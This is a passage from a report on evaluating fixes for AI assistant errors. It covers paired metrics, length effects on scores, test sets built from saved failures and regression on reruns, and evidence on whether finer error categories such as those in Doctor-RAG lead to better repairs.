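Citation checks may have a similar drawback. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question in Rao and colleagues' main test but 11.1 with the link-checking tool. The tests were not designed for this comparison, so other differences could explain the drop. Still, a team that sees fewer dead links should check whether the number of useful links has fallen too.

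Longer answers tend to contain more errors because they make more claims. GPT-5.5's error rate per claim improved much more than its error rate per answer because its answers made more claims. Length can also inflate scores that reward useful content. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1 before adjusting for length. But GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, while GPT-5's averaged 2,904. After OpenAI applied a penalty for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

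The simplest safeguard is to choose a second measure before making a fix. A team trying to reduce false claims should also count refusals and correct claims per answer, and a team trying to reduce refusals should also count confident errors.

### Turning labelled failures into a test set

To find out whether a fix works, a team can save labelled failures and rerun the same questions after every change. Each record needs the question, any earlier messages, the date, the retrieved pages, the faulty answer, its labels and a correct answer with its source. The team can rerun a question with the saved pages to test whether the model reads them better, or with a live search to test the whole product. If it uses a live search, the correct answer may have changed since the original date.

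A test set that contains only past failures exaggerates improvement. Suppose an assistant has an 80% chance of getting each question right on any run. After one run of 1,000 questions, the team saves about 200 failures. If it reruns those questions without changing anything, about 160 of the answers will be right, so a useless fix would seem to have removed 80% of the errors. Real errors are usually more persistent, but in *Doctor-RAG*, rerunning one system unchanged turned 12.2% of its wrong answers into right ones. The team should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one and compare the results.

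Testing a fix only on past failures can't reveal whether it introduces errors into answers that were right. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) gave a model feedback on 200 answers, of which 124 were initially correct. The feedback repaired five of the 76 wrong answers but spoiled three of the correct ones, for a net gain of two. A test on the failures alone would have shown only the five repairs. A more selective form of feedback repaired one answer and spoiled none, so the final scores were almost the same, 126 and 125 out of 200. The counts are too small to show which form is safer, but reporting only the final scores would hide how many answers each one repaired and spoiled.

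The set should therefore include a random sample of sound answers, and the team should compare the two versions question by question. The team should also record whether the original error returned and whether the new answer contains any other error, as OpenAI does with conversations users have flagged.

Developers who check the same questions after every change will gradually fit the product to them. Leung and colleagues used the same questions to choose their fixes and to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may not carry over to new questions. Hiding some failures from the developers and regularly adding new ones gives a fairer result.

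### Whether finer categories lead to better repairs

Doctor-RAG provides some of the most direct evidence that diagnosis helps, and it uses only four categories. Each has its own repair:

- Format error: rewrite an answer that is right in substance but has the wrong form.
- Reasoning error: keep the documents and redo the reasoning from the first mistake.
- Retriever error: reword the query and retrieve more documents.
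- Search error: make a new plan from the point where the search went in the wrong direction.

With the small model Qwen3-8B, this method repaired 21.8% of one system's wrong answers, compared with 12.2% for a plain rerun. Across all the systems tested, it repaired 22.1% of errors when the diagnosis matched that of a larger model and 10.5% when it didn't. Matching diagnoses also led to more repairs within each category other than the easy format errors, so those errors alone don't explain the difference. For search errors, the method repaired 16.5% with a matching diagnosis and 7.2% without one.

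Errors that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair, so the diagnosis may not account for all of this difference. In a better test, the researchers replaced the four repairs with one generic repair. They report that this reduced the improvement in exact answers by 7 to 11 percentage points, though their table shows a drop of only about 5 points for one of the three question sets. The researchers applied the method only to answers already known to be wrong, so the results don't show how often it would spoil a correct answer.

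In tests on other tasks, naming the error also helped, usually by a modest amount. In *MedEvo* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, hints based on the type of error led to successful repairs in 71.8% of cases, compared with 64.5% for generic hints. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that not sorting errors into categories lowered the score on a logic test by about 2 points.

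Knowing the type of an error may not be enough to fix it. *Why, Where, How* (2026) compared methods for repairing faulty database queries and gave every method the correct error type. The method with a specific procedure for each type still beat the next best by 0.9 to 11.8 points with every model tested. This fits the results from Doctor-RAG, where a category is useful because it determines what the system does next.

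These comparisons show that having categories helps, but they don't show whether having more of them helps further. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its system generates a list of failure codes from records of a particular agent's work, and the agent uses the list to review itself. On 50 programming tasks, an agent solved 30 when it reviewed its work without a list, 34 with a general list of 14 failure modes, and 35 with a list made for the task. Most of the gain came with the general list, and a difference of one task could easily be chance.

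The team also tested 133 difficult questions about supplied documents, which are closer to an assistant's usual work. The agent answered 59 correctly with an ordinary review and 69 with a tailored list of 15 codes. Twenty questions were answered correctly only with the list, and ten only with the ordinary review. If the two reviews were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time. In a separate test, codes organised into groups did slightly better than a flat list, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

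Finer labels are also harder to assign. Leung and colleagues' automatic labeller agreed with people on the stage of an error 57.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the exact type. If each type triggered a different automatic repair, many answers would get the wrong repair.

Even so, some fine distinctions matter. The same scheme separates splitting errors where passages are too short from those where they are too long. An engineer who knew only that 239 errors came from splitting documents would not know whether to make the passages longer or shorter. Two labels that lead to the same repair add work for reviewers without helping the engineer, although a newsroom may still want them for other reasons, such as legal risk.

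The evidence supports a small set of categories that lead to different repairs, with finer labels where they would change the repair. The evidence for long lists of categories is much weaker. A fairer test would give engineers the same failures with either broad or fine labels, then compare how well their repairs work on new questions.
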